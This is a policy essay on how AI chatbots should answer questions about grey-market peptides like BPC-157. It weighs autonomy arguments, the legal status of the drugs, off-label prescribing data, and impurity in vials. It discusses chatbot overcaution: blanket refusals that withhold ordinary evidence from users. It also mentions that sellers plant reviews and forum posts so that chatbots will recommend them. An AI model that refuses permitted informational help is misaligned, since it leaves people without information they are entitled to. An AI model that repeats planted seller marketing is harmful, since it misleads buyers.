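A recommendation also lends the seller credibility. A popular chatbot that recommends a bad seller could send thousands of people to the same contaminated batch, while a friend would mislead only a few. The more buyers trust such answers, the more sellers will pay to appear in them. Some buyers may be children. A moderator of r/biohackers told 404 Media that teenagers were posting about wanting to grow taller, and that vendors were using AI manipulation to get young people to buy from them.

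These objections don't justify silence. A buyer who gets only "I can't help with that" will probably turn to a search engine or a forum and find the same sellers, without a warning. Most online shops for medicines are no safer. The US National Association of Boards of Pharmacy estimates that 95% of websites selling prescription-only medicines operate illegally, according to the AMA's *What your patients must know about Rx shopping online*. Experts who spoke to Madden-Smith in New Zealand also think the lack of information is pushing peptide use into private and unsafe spaces.

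A chatbot that declines to name a supplier can still tell the buyer that it has no reliable way to rank these sellers, that some of them write reviews and forum posts for chatbots to find, and that a purity figure doesn't measure sterility. This will not satisfy a buyer who only wants a link, and some people will choose a worse seller than the chatbot might have happened to recommend. These drawbacks seem acceptable while the AI has so little basis for choosing. That judgment would change if an independent body regularly bought vials anonymously and published full results for each batch. An AI could then report those results accurately, though the sale would still be unlawful.

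### Lawful routes

The lawful options depend on the drug. Someone who wants retatrutide can look for a clinical trial in a public register. In a trial, staff monitor participants and the contents of the vial are known, but the person may not qualify, may live too far away or may receive a placebo. A doctor can also discuss approved weight-loss drugs. An American who wants BPC-157 may be able to get a compounded version on prescription, depending on the state, but evidence that it works is still missing. Many other peptides have no lawful source, and the chatbot should say so.

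When someone is looking for a pharmacy, a chatbot should send them to an official register and let them check for themselves. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) offers a Safe Site Search Tool and also keeps a "not recommended" list. All six websites in the 2024 semaglutide test were on that list, including the three scams, which had demanded extra money, supposedly to clear customs.

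Clinics and telehealth companies also compete for places in AI answers. They took several of the top places in 5WPR's table, and 5WPR ends its study by offering its services to peptide clinics. A chatbot asked for the "best peptide clinic" may therefore repeat marketing too. A register can confirm that a pharmacy has a licence, though not which pharmacy is best, and a seller can't change the register by posting on Reddit.

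## Does an adult's right to decide include a claim to an answer?

An adult who is free to inject a peptide has a good claim to hear what researchers do and don't know about it. The claim to practical help is weaker, because one person's freedom to do something does not usually oblige others to help. A chatbot also can't be obliged to give the right dose of BPC-157, because no one knows what it is.

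### From freedom to information

The self-determination argument has three steps:

1. A competent adult may take risks with his own body if the harm falls mainly on him.
2. He needs information to make an informed choice about those risks.
3. Anyone who has the information and withholds it therefore obstructs a choice that is his to make.

If the argument works, a chatbot that refuses to discuss BPC-157 wrongs the adult who asks about it.

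The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of the first step in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce someone only to prevent harm to others, and wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He thought others may reason or plead with a person for his own good, but may not force him.

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, applies this thinking to medicines. Under the doctrine of informed consent, doctors must explain a patient's options and accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment, even when refusing endangers her. In *Three arguments against prescription requirements*, Flanigan argues that the same reasons give patients a right to take drugs without a doctor's permission. Her 2017 book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* adds that a drug's safety is partly a value judgement. Anomaly explains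 in a review of the book that Flanigan accepts that doctors usually know more about a drug's effects, but thinks the patient has to decide how the risks fit into her life as a whole.

Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, makes a broader claim on behalf of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to exceed ordinary human limits. He argues that the rights to life, freedom and the pursuit of happiness mean little to people who do not control their own bodies. From these rights he derives morphological freedom, a right to modify oneself as one wishes. It covers enhancement as well as treatment, so a weightlifter could invoke it as readily as a patient.

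Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, holds a political version of this view. In a May 2025 interview reported by Undark, he said the FDA's job is to do the science and tell the public what it has learned, not to dictate what patients can take. He said people who want an experimental drug should be free to take it. He accepted that this would bring "a lot of charlatans" and some bad results, but thought that leaving everything to drug companies wasn't working either.

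### Can people judge the risk?

In a debate on self-medication in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2017), Craig Klugman of DePaul University rejects Flanigan's first step. According to the editors' summary, he argues that doctors and pharmacists train for years to learn which treatments suit which patients, and that patients lack both that knowledge and the time to acquire it when they are ill. Flanigan replies in *Autonomy's Past and Future* (2017) that if people can't understand their treatment options, Klugman should abandon informed consent as well.

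Her answer is a good reply to the claim that ordinary adults are incapable of choosing, but a weaker reply to the claim that they are badly informed. A patient who refuses surgery has normally heard a clinician explain the consequences, while someone who buys a vial online may have heard only from the seller. One clinic owner told listeners of Andrew Huberman's popular podcast that an injection containing BPC-157 was "awesome, super-safe". Victor Prisk, an orthopaedic surgeon, told Undark that he understands the appeal of letting patients educate themselves, but that hype about BPC-157 misleads them, particularly when it comes from other doctors.

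This objection supports answering questions. If buyers judge badly because their information is poor, a chatbot that explains the human studies accurately improves their choices. Christina Sandefur, a lawyer at the libertarian Goldwater Institute, also points out in *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017) that people already make foolish choices about herbal supplements and magnetic bracelets, which shops sell without FDA oversight.

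But both Flanigan and Kennedy assume that someone will supply good information. Flanigan wants public officials and health providers to certify drugs and explain their risks and benefits. Alison Bateman-House of New York University, replying in *Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (2017), was unsure what certification would involve and wondered whether the FDA would still check that drugs match their labels. Nobody checks this for grey-market vials. Kennedy's plan depends on the FDA having science to report, and it has very little on BPC-157. Gary Brecka, who interviewed Kennedy, promotes a BPC-157 nasal spray blend on his own website for $375.

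### Freedom to act and help with acting

The third step of the self-determination argument is the weakest. Philosophers call a right against interference a negative right. My right to climb a mountain, for example, means that you may not block the path, but it doesn't require you to lend me a rope.

Sandberg says that morphological freedom is a negative right. If he wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to help him. He allows that compassion might create a duty to help in some cases. So even a committed defender of body modification does not claim that a right to inject a peptide includes a right to assistance.

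Mill's position is more favourable to the person asking. "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do," he writes in the final chapter of *On Liberty*. This principle protects people who want to give advice, so it counts against a law that bans chatbots from discussing peptides, but it does not forbid a company to keep its chatbot off the subject. Elsewhere, Mill says that human beings "owe to each other help to distinguish the better from the worse". Telling someone that no trial has tested BPC-157 injected under the skin is help of that kind, whereas teaching him to inject it helps him carry out a decision.

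Mill was less sure about advisers who profit from what they recommend. He saw "considerable force" in the case for restricting people who make a living by encouraging a harmful habit, but he left the question open. A peptide seller's chatbot raises the same doubt. A general AI company also benefits when people use its product, but it has much less reason to care whether they buy peptides.

Declining to help a user is different from obstructing his choice. A chatbot that says it won't discuss peptides leaves him free to look elsewhere, but one that describes the animal results without mentioning the shortage of human data comes much closer to obstructing that choice.

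### A US court and the right to unapproved drugs

A group of terminally ill patients and their supporters made a version of Flanigan's argument before the D.C. Circuit in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). The Alliance wanted companies to be able to sell these patients experimental drugs that had passed Phase I, the first stage of testing in people, but the FDA refused. The Alliance argued that the US Constitution's protection of liberty covers a dying patient who has no approved treatment left and wants, with a doctor's advice, to seek such a drug. A divided panel accepted this argument in 2006, but the full court reheard the case and rejected it by eight votes to two.

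The majority asked whether the right was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The Alliance pointed out that until 1962 the government had left doctors and patients to judge whether a drug worked. The majority replied that American governments had regulated dangerous drugs since a Virginia act of 1736, and that a drug that has only completed Phase I has not been shown to be safe. They also noted the drug industry's objection that the 1938 drug safety law, which Congress went on to pass, would take away Americans' right to self-medication.

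The Alliance then argued that if a patient may refuse the food and water that keep him alive, he must also be free to fight for his life with a risky drug. The majority answered that the right to refuse treatment comes from a long legal tradition of treating forced medication as battery. That tradition protects people from unwanted treatment but doesn't entitle them to "affirmative access" to a product that might kill them. The judges also asked whether patients would have a right to force drug companies to supply them, a question the Alliance had barely answered.

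Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, accused the majority of confusing whether a right exists with whether the government has good enough reasons to limit it. She thought the law's long-standing respect for attempts to save one's own life showed that the right existed, and that the government should then have to justify its restrictions. As CertPool's docket for *Abigail Alliance* shows, the Supreme Court declined to take the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

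The ruling is a poor guide to what is morally right, since a legal tradition can be mistaken. It also concerned selling drugs, and the court did not consider whether anyone may explain them. But it offers little support for a constitutional right to buy BPC-157 for a sore shoulder. Even the dissent relied on the importance of saving a life, and someone with a sore shoulder isn't dying and probably has other treatments to try.

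The majority left Congress free to decide differently, and in 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act. Under the Act, patients with life-threatening conditions and no approved options don't need the FDA's permission to seek certain drugs that have passed Phase I. It doesn't require companies to supply those drugs, so even this law gives patients no claim to a company's help.

### A library, a pharmacist or a friend

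A chatbot's obligations to its users may depend on whether it is most like a librarian, a pharmacist or a friend. A librarian will fetch a published study for anyone without asking what the reader plans to do. A pharmacist is accountable for her advice, so she asks about other medicines and may refuse to dispense, though she would normally explain why. A friend can tell you bluntly that you're being foolish, and can refuse to help with the injection without violating your rights.

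When a user asks what the human studies of BPC-157 found, the chatbot is doing a librarian's work, and a refusal seems hard to justify. But because it writes the answer itself instead of handing over the studies, it can introduce errors. When the user asks it to choose a dose, it takes on part of a pharmacist's job without a licence or the user's medical records.

Sandberg wants individuals to make decisions about their own bodies partly because a central authority's mistakes affect everyone under its policy, while an individual's mostly affect only that person. This argument is harder to apply to a popular chatbot, whose mistakes can also reach many people whether it answers or refuses. It may recommend a bad dose to thousands of people, or refuse to explain the evidence to just as many.

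Someone whose friend won't discuss peptides can ask another friend. If all the main chatbots followed the same restrictive policy, he would have a harder time getting an answer, although he could still read the published studies and the FDA's reviews. The claim to information therefore gets stronger as people rely more on AI to find and explain it. The claim to have a chatbot choose a dose does not get stronger in the same way, because relying on a chatbot doesn't make it any better at choosing doses.

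### Choosing when nobody knows

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave soft paternalism its fullest defence in *Harm to Self* (1986). On this view, other people may interfere with a risky choice only to make sure that it is informed and voluntary. Mill had given an example over a century earlier. If a man is about to cross a bridge that an observer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the observer may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the observer should warn a clear-headed adult and let him decide. Mill also accepted warning labels on poisons, because any buyer would want to know that the contents are poisonous, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale.

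Mill thought it was justified to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. A chatbot can give a warning in a sentence, so it rarely needs to do anything similar. It can start by pointing out the missing clinical trials and asking whether the user has had cancer. A soft paternalist, who would interfere only to make sure a choice is informed and voluntary, would not object to this. Once the user understands the warning, a soft paternalist has no further reason to withhold information.

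BPC-157 is more like a bridge that nobody has properly inspected. It is reasonable to ask whether a person who wants to take it understands what researchers have found and how much they haven't. A strict soft paternalist might say that nobody can make an informed choice until the missing information exists, so people should wait. That test is less reasonable because no adult could meet it, which would turn a check on whether the choice is informed into a ban. Someone who understands the limits of the evidence may still take BPC-157, but he has no claim to a made-up safety limit, and trusting one would make his choice less informed.

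Some users do seem to understand that nobody knows the long-term risk. The man who took BPC-157 for chronic joint pain told Undark that "accepting some unknowns in terms of safety is reasonable for life-changing medication". He had combed through the research and written a free 57-page guide to peptides. Few buyers will do that much work, but they can understand the uncertainty without it.

Volunteers in the first trials of a new drug also accept uncertainty, and most people think they have a right to. The D.C. Circuit's description of drug testing shows how their situation differs from that of someone injecting peptides at home.

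| Stage | Phase I volunteer | Person injecting a grey-market vial at home |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first dose | The company must satisfy the FDA that testing in people is appropriate | Nobody has to review the plan |
| During use | Researchers look for side effects as the dose rises | The user watches for symptoms |
| After a serious, unexpected reaction | The company must notify the FDA, which can halt the trial | Other buyers may never hear of it |
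| Afterwards | The results help decide whether and how to continue testing | There may be a post on a forum |

Roughly 80 people have received BPC-157 in published studies, which is the upper end of the usual range for a single Phase I study (20 to 80 participants). Trials after Phase I can still uncover serious harm. The court cited milrinone, a heart drug that an expanded trial linked to a 28% increase in deaths. Someone taking it outside a trial could not have detected that increase without a comparison group.

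These differences make injecting at home more dangerous and less useful to other people, but they don't invalidate the user's consent. They do weaken the comparison with volunteers, because consent alone doesn't justify a trial. Regulators and ethics committees can stop a study even if people want to join it. A defender of self-medication can reply that those bodies protect volunteers from researchers with their own goals, whereas nobody is using a man who experiments on himself. That seems right if he picks his own dose. But a chatbot that picks doses for thousands of people starts to resemble a researcher running a trial, except that nobody is monitoring the participants or collecting the results.

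### Minors and athletes

Mill excluded children from his principle, and Sandberg confines his argument to informed, consenting adults, so a 16-year-old can't use either argument to demand help with an injection. But a chatbot often doesn't know who is asking. Treating everyone as a child would be the kind of policy Mill objected to when he criticised limits on the number of beer-houses, which inconvenience everybody because some people would drink too much.

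An honest account of the evidence is suitable for teenagers and may put them off using the peptides, so only help with injection needs to depend on age. A chatbot will sometimes guess a user's age wrongly, but having to confirm it is a small inconvenience for an adult compared with the risk to a child.

Athletes can harm their competitors. Mill thought that people who lose a fair contest have no complaint, but that society may step in when the winner used fraud. An athlete who secretly takes a banned peptide while claiming to follow the rules is committing that kind of fraud. A chatbot should tell him that BPC-157 is banned, which protects him and his rivals, but it should not help him avoid a positive test. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, athletes are responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, even if they took it by accident. Matthew Fedoruk, chief science officer of the US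 Anti-Doping Agency, told Undark that a vial sold as a peptide could contain a steroid. None of this applies to a gym-goer who doesn't compete.

Klugman argues in *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (Cato Unbound, 2017) that some drugs harm people other than the user, and that this calls for paternalism. Flanigan accepts regulation in such cases and would restrict antibiotics, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that can kill other people. Nobody has identified a comparable danger to others from BPC-157.

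### Would easy access stop the trials?

Easy access might also harm future patients by making trials less likely. Drug companies pay for trials because they hope to be the only seller of an approved drug for some years. They may sell less of it if people can already buy it elsewhere. The cell biologist Paul Knoepfler notes that potentially hundreds of thousands of people already take these peptides. Trials also become harder to run. Christopher Milne, a former research director at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, told Undark that people may prefer a grey-market vial to the risk of getting a placebo. Participants might also secretly add their own BPC-157, and researchers would struggle to catch them because it leaves the blood quickly.

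Experience with compounded peptides may not make up for the missing trials. National Law Review doubts that doctors would learn much from it, because the ingredients vary too much for results to be comparable.

The usual reply is that people aren't waiting for trials, as supporters of compounding told the FDA's advisers in July. This is a good reason to doubt that restrictions will bring the trials back, but wider access might still do further damage.

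The history of BPC-157 suggests that grey-market access is not the main obstacle to trials. Pliva's colitis trial appeared in 2005 and no larger one followed, yet bodybuilders took up peptides only around 2010, according to the criminologist Luke Turnock. The grey market therefore can't explain the lack of a larger trial in those first years. Lilly kept testing retatrutide after it became popular in gyms. But Lilly had already invested heavily in a drug that worked, so its example is weaker evidence of whether a company would start from scratch with BPC-157.

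Restrictions may have encouraged a little research. Edwin Lee, the Florida endocrinologist behind the three small uncontrolled studies of BPC-157, told Undark he hoped such work would persuade the FDA to allow compounding. He said more studies were under way, including one with a comparison group. His first study came out in 2021, before the FDA's 2023 restriction, so the restriction can't be his only motive.

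The incentive argument is mostly about who may sell a drug. A chatbot that helped many people buy and use peptides might add slightly to the problem, but one that explains what evidence is missing probably does not. A chatbot could also warn trial participants that taking their own supply could spoil the results.

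## Should an AI be stricter here than with approved drugs used off-label?

Doctors often prescribe approved drugs for uses with little research behind them, so weak evidence alone can't justify treating peptides more strictly. But an AI system has good reason to be stricter about choosing a dose of BPC-157, because even a poorly supported off-label prescription usually involves a drug whose doses and side effects researchers have studied in people. It has much less reason to be stricter about discussing BPC-157, and the peptide's legal status should barely affect the medical part of an answer.

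### How well supported is off-label prescribing?

The usual starting point is a 2001 survey of US doctors that recorded which drugs they chose for each diagnosis. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used it to study 160 common drugs. They judged whether strong scientific evidence supported each use the FDA had not approved. About 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support (95% confidence interval 61–84%).

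About 15% of all uses of these drugs were therefore both off-label and poorly supported (0.21 × 0.73). A chatbot that refused whenever the evidence was weak would refuse about 15 of every 100 questions about ordinary prescriptions, if people asked about common drugs in the same proportions.

Later studies measured slightly different things. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 adults at primary care clinics in Quebec, where doctors had to record the reason for every new prescription. According to MDedge, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, a study of Americans between 2016 and 2021, put off-label use at 25% and classed 54% of all uses as contraindicated, meaning standard guidance advises against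 the drug for a patient with that condition or history. An approved use can therefore still be a bad choice for a particular person.

The share of off-label use that lacks sufficient evidence varies widely between hospitals and specialties, from about 2.5% to 41% in the studies that *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reviews. In one obstetrics department, that share fell from 30% to 9% among inpatients after a new law required doctors to have evidence for such uses, although a before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused the drop. Nobody has a good current figure for all off-label prescribing. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, a 2025 paper about an antidepressant that doctors often prescribe for insomnia, says comprehensive measurements are sparse and still cites the 2001 survey.

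Dresser and Frader (2009), in *Off-Label Prescribing*, point out that off-label prescribing can be the standard of care, and that cancer doctors and paediatricians could not do their jobs without it. An estimated 50–75% of cancer therapies are off-label, according to *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*. A chatbot can therefore infer very little about the evidence for a treatment from the word "off-label".

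A Quebec study by Eguale and colleagues linked weaker evidence for a drug's use to more adverse events. Pharmacy Times' *off label drug use makes adverse events more likely* gives rates of 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months for approved uses and 21.7 for off-label uses without strong evidence, or about 1.5 and 2.6 events a year for every 100 people taking a drug. Off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but doctors may have tried unproven uses on people who were sicker in ways the records did not show. Even so, the study is a reason to be more careful when evidence is weak, whether or not the use is on the label.

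### What the off-label patient's doctor still knows

In the 2001 survey, 83% of gabapentin use was off-label, the highest share of any drug. The FDA has approved it for certain seizures and for nerve pain after shingles. A doctor who prescribes it for back pain may have little evidence that it will help, but she knows what range of doses people have taken in trials, that the kidneys clear the drug, and that it often causes dizziness and sleepiness. She also knows that taking it with an opioid can dangerously slow a patient's breathing.

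Some of that knowledge may not apply to the new use. *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs* notes that a drug's lack of approval for a use doesn't show that it is harmful there, but that evidence of safety in one clinical situation may not hold in another. Patients with back pain may be older than those in the original trials, or more likely to take opioids. The doctor can still start from the existing evidence on the drug. For BPC-157, the benefit, the dose and the rate of side effects are all unknown.

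Grey-market peptides and off-label drugs are therefore not equally uncertain, although people who defend peptides are right that studies haven't proven the benefits of most off-label uses either.

### The argument for being stricter

The argument that AI should be stricter with grey-market peptides has three premises:

1. An AI should be more cautious when its answer could lead to more expected harm, and when nobody else is likely to catch a mistake.
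2. Uncertain legality, uncertain purity and missing human data each increase the expected harm, remove a check, or do both.
3. Being more cautious means saying less.

If all three are true, an AI should say less about a grey-market peptide than about an approved drug used off-label.

Expected harm depends on how likely an injury is and how severe it would be. Most people would accept that a pharmacist should take more care over a blood thinner than over throat lozenges. It is also reasonable to consider whether anyone else might catch a chatbot's mistake. A doctor may correct one about an off-label drug at the patient's next appointment, but someone injecting a grey-market peptide at home may have no appointment.

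But the lack of other checks also makes a correct answer more valuable. A man without a doctor may learn only from the chatbot that a swollen face after an injection is an emergency. The first premise therefore supports taking more care to get the answer right, but doesn't show that the chatbot should say less.

The second premise combines three grounds that often occur together but don't have to, because the same compound can be an approved medicine, a compounded therapy and an illicit enhancement drug (epocrates, *Illicit peptides slip through gaps in US drug policy*, 2026, summarizing a *JAMA* article). Cases in which only some of the grounds apply make it easier to see how much each one matters.

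### Six cases

| Case | Uncertain legality | Uncertain purity | Missing human data | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabapentin prescribed for back pain | No | No | On benefit; much less on dose and side effects | Doctor and pharmacist |
| A friend's leftover gabapentin, taken for back pain | The friend may not lawfully supply it | Little, if the tablets are in their original packaging | On benefit; much less on dose and side effects | Nobody |
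| Semaglutide sold as a research chemical | Sale for injection is unlawful | Yes | No, for the approved uses | Nobody |
| Retatrutide sold as a research chemical | Sale for injection is unlawful | Yes | Some; large trials exist, but no regulator has approved the drug | Nobody |
| BPC-157 from a licensed pharmacy | Yes; HHS does not enforce the federal rule, and states differ | Some | Yes, on almost everything | Prescriber and pharmacist |
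| BPC-157 sold as a research chemical | Sale for injection is unlawful | Yes | Yes, on almost everything | Nobody |

The two gabapentin cases involve the same tablets and the same evidence, so they differ mainly in whether a professional is involved. Semaglutide and BPC-157 from the same website have the same legal problem and similar doubts about quality, so any reason for a chatbot to treat them differently must be how much human data each has. BPC-157 is equally untested whether it comes from a pharmacy or a website, so any reason to treat those sources differently must be the law, the quality of the product or the prescriber.

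### Legality mostly concerns compliance

Suppose a pharmacy in Texas makes two identical vials of BPC-157, one for a patient in Texas and one for a patient in Kentucky, where the pharmacy board has told pharmacies not to ship it. Both patients ask a chatbot what the human studies found. The chatbot has no reason to answer them differently, since the drug would affect their bodies in the same way, but its answers should differ if they ask whether the pharmacy may ship it to them.

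A supporter of strictness could reply that unlawful products are more dangerous because nobody inspects the seller or recalls a bad batch. That is often true, but those dangers already count under uncertain purity and missing checks. Counting them again under legality would overstate the case for strictness.

A chatbot can't test a vial, so it might use legal status as a rough guide to danger. Recent US policy shows how this could mislead it. The FDA's *regulatory policy information* records that in April 2026 the agency proposed to exclude semaglutide from the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may compound to meet a clinical need. HHS later justified its leniency towards BPC-157 and five other peptides partly by the lack of approved products. Both decisions may make sense as ways to manage supply. But semaglutide has been through large trials and BPC-157 has not, so a chatbot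 that treated these decisions as safety ratings would wrongly rank BPC-157 as the safer drug.

The law is also in dispute. BioSpace's *HHS clears compounding pharmacies to manufacture 6 unapproved peptides* quotes Jim Stansel, general counsel of the drug-industry group PhRMA, as saying HHS is telling the FDA to "ignore the law and allow illegal compounding". The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, which represents compounding pharmacies, welcomed the policy. If answers about side effects depended on legality, a chatbot would have to settle this disagreement before it could describe what happened to the 12 women in a bladder study.

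An AI system is justified in refusing to arrange an unlawful purchase. For most other questions, it should answer and add a paragraph about who may sell the drug, whether customs could stop it and whether the user's state or country has different rules.

### Purity is a reason to doubt the calculation

The contents of the vial directly affect safety. CBS News bought a $90 vial labelled as retatrutide from a corner shop in Brooklyn and had scientists at the University of Iowa test it. They found filler and 13 bacterial colonies but no peptide, Gounder (2026) reports in *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof*. Even good advice about the dose of retatrutide would not have made that vial safe to inject. However, a single vial is little evidence of how common such products are, and most tested vials do contain the named peptide.

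A refusal would not have made the vial safe either. The buyer needs to know that the calculation depends on the label, and that a chatbot can't tell from a description of clear liquid whether it contains bacteria. Uncertain purity is therefore mainly a reason to change what the answer says. It is also a reason to refuse one particular request, which is to confirm that a vial is genuine or safe.

Semaglutide sold as a research chemical is a useful test case because the approved drug has a public dosing schedule, which a chatbot would normally explain to anyone. If the chatbot withheld the schedule from someone with a research vial, he could find it on the manufacturer's website. But he would not learn there that vials from unlicensed sellers have contained about a third more drug than their labels stated. The chatbot should explain that the schedule was designed for a product of known strength,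 so following it exactly with this vial could still give the wrong dose. It should also suggest getting the approved drug through a prescriber.

Contaminated drugs also reach patients outside the grey market. In 2012, fungus in steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, made 753 people ill and killed 64 of them. Researchers had studied the steroid for decades, and doctors had prescribed and given the injections, most of them near the spine, which was an off-label use.

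That history matters for BPC-157 from a pharmacy. The HHS policy requires a laboratory certificate for the raw powder but, as Gounder points out, doesn't add a test of the finished injection. A pharmacy product still deserves more trust than a vial from a corner shop, because the pharmacy has to show where its ingredient came from. A chatbot should say so without calling the product equivalent to an approved medicine.

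### Missing data limit what anyone can say

Someone inclined to refuse may mistake a lack of human research for evidence that a drug is dangerous. HHS comes close to the opposite mistake, treating it as evidence of safety. In its policy, as quoted by Gounder, HHS calls the FDA reviewers' safety concerns about the peptide TB-500 "inferential rather than observed" and says their conclusion about another peptide, KPV, "reflects an absence of information rather than an observed signal".

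Researchers have given BPC-157 to roughly 80 people, which is too few to rule out a serious side effect in one person in 100. But that doesn't show that such a side effect exists, so a chatbot that simply called BPC-157 dangerous would overstate the evidence.

Missing data are a safety problem, and they also mean that some questions have no known answer. A chatbot should not present any amount of BPC-157 as an established dose, because there isn't one. It can answer most other questions about the drug by describing what researchers have and haven't found. It can say more about retatrutide, including how often trial participants had nausea or abnormal skin sensations, although regulators have not finished reviewing those results.

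Data about a drug can make a chatbot both more useful and more careful, as in the case of the man taking his friend's gabapentin. Taking gabapentin with an opioid has a more immediate known danger than anything researchers have linked to BPC-157, so a chatbot that discussed gabapentin freely but refused to discuss BPC-157 could not justify this by known short-term harm. But it can ask the man about opioids, alcohol and kidney disease, and tell him not to take the tablets if any of his answers suggests he is at risk. It has far fewer useful questions to ask about BPC-157 because nobody has worked out who is most at risk.

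Recognising that data are missing takes some care. In *Our Patients May Already Be Using Peptides. Counseling Matters* (2026), Baxt and Nadolsky say that no human trials of TB-500 exist. They describe a TB-500 trial that was described as "fictional" in its entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial register, until 7 November 2026. A chatbot that judged the evidence by counting registered trials might have told users that TB-500 had been tested in humans.

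### Does more caution mean saying less?

Doctors often have reason to tell patients more about a treatment with little evidence behind it than about a routine one, such as an antibiotic for a chest infection. The Los Angeles Times' *Prescribing drugs 'off-label'* (2009) describes a proposal to call an off-label use "suppositional" if there is little evidence for it, if doctors have used the drug widely for less than three to five years, or if the prescription differs greatly from the approved use. The doctor should then explain why she is suggesting the drug, its known risks and the alternatives.

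This is a serious objection to the third premise. If a chatbot followed the same principle, it would say more about the evidence for BPC-157 than about the evidence for a well-tested drug, because more about BPC-157 is uncertain. A one-sentence refusal would leave out the information that the user most needs because he has no doctor.

The proposal doesn't support answering every question, though. A doctor who explains that the evidence is weak can still decide not to prescribe, because telling the patient more does not make every prescription reasonable. A chatbot can similarly explain more about an untested drug while giving fewer instructions for taking it.

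Supporters of strictness reasonably reply that users may remember the dose and forget the caveats, since the dose is what they need to fill a syringe. Suppose a chatbot writes 300 words about missing trials and then mentions a dose that is common on forums. The user writes the dose on the box, and a week later he passes it on to a friend at the gym, who never sees the caveats.

No study appears to have measured how often this happens with answers about peptides. Researchers could test it by randomly giving people an answer with or without a forum dose, then asking them a week later what they remember and what they would do. For now it is a plausible guess about human behaviour, and a company should probably take it seriously because the forum dose has so little value.

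The worry that users will separate a dose from its caveat applies most strongly to a dose the chatbot supplies itself, and leaving out that number avoids the problem. The worry applies less to arithmetic on an amount the user has already chosen, although converting a guess into exact syringe units may make him trust it more. It applies slightly even to an honest summary of the research, because people can scale up the doses given to rats. The chatbot could leave out the human conversion but still explain that researchers used doses a thousandfold apart and sometimes saw similar effects, which is one of the best reasons to distrust any dose on a forum.

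The third premise is therefore only partly right. More caution should mean giving fewer unsupported instructions, and it will often mean explaining more. The revised argument justifies refusing to choose a dose of BPC-157, but no longer justifies refusing to discuss the peptide.

The same rule should apply to approved drugs. If a parent asks a chatbot to scale an adult medicine down for a two-year-old, and no one has studied the drug in young children, the chatbot shouldn't make up a dose just because the medicine came from a pharmacy. Doctors often prescribe off-label for children, sometimes with good evidence, so the chatbot would have to check the evidence for that drug. A policy that was strict about peptides and relaxed about every approved drug would miss this case.

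### What should change on the day a regulator lists BPC-157?

If the FDA added BPC-157 to the 503A Bulks List tomorrow without any new trial being completed, the evidence for a dose would not change. A chatbot that had refused to give a dose because no human data support one would still have the same reason to refuse. If it became willing to recommend a dose after the listing, its earlier refusal must have been based on the drug's legal status.

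| Part of the answer | Change on listing day? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it heal tendons? | No | The studies are the same |
| What dose should I choose? | No | Nobody has found an effective or safe dose |
| Can a pharmacy make it? | Yes | Federal law has changed, though state rules may differ |
| Where could I get it lawfully? | Yes | The chatbot can mention a prescriber and a licensed pharmacy |
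| What is in my research vial? | No | The listing does not affect a vial that someone already owns |
| Has the FDA approved it? | The answer is still no, but needs more emphasis | Buyers may mistake a listing for approval |

Something close to this test took place on 28 October 2026, when HHS announced that it would not enforce the ban on pharmacy compounding. With no new clinical trial, the announcement changed what pharmacies could do without expecting federal action, though it was not a listing.

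For many customers, little changed in practice either. The telehealth companies Noom and Hims & Hers both launched peptide services in mid-November. *Is BPC-157 Legal Now?* (Rennie, 2026) found none of the six peptides in either product range, although the timing of the launches suggested that the policy had made them possible. Money Talks News reports that Hims & Hers plans to add BPC-157 and TB-500 when regulations allow. If a chatbot had relaxed its answers about BPC-157 on 28 October, most of the people asking would still have had the same untested vials as the day before.

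Some users will eventually have a prescription, and under the first premise a chatbot has good reason to treat them differently. If a woman's prescriber has chosen her dose and the pharmacy has printed it on the label, a chatbot can help her follow the instructions and tell her to call the pharmacy if they are unclear. It should still explain that the prescriber chose the dose without evidence from good human trials. She gets more practical help because someone is responsible for her treatment, which is equally true whether her prescriber is working under a temporary policy or a formal listing.

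A regulator's decision can itself be evidence. If FDA scientists reviewed a drug and concluded that it met their criteria, someone who had not read the studies would have some reason to trust it more. But the FDA's scientists published their review of BPC-157 and recommended against it. Gounder explains that a listing would require the FDA to find that its four criteria favoured the peptide, whereas the October policy relies on Kennedy's own finding that it protects patients. If the FDA does list BPC-157 one day, a chatbot should examine the FDA's reasons and change its medical answer only if new ones justify it.

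The legal status of BPC-157 changed three times between September 2023, when the FDA restricted it, and October 2026, but the evidence changed little. Zeldes, speaking for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Testimony Before the Food and Drug Administration’s Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee*, says that no new clinical evidence since the 2023 decision shows that the peptide is safe or effective. Two studies appeared in that time, but they involved 14 people in total and had no control groups. A chatbot that adjusted its medical advice to each legal change would have become stricter and then more relaxed, even though little new was known about the drug.

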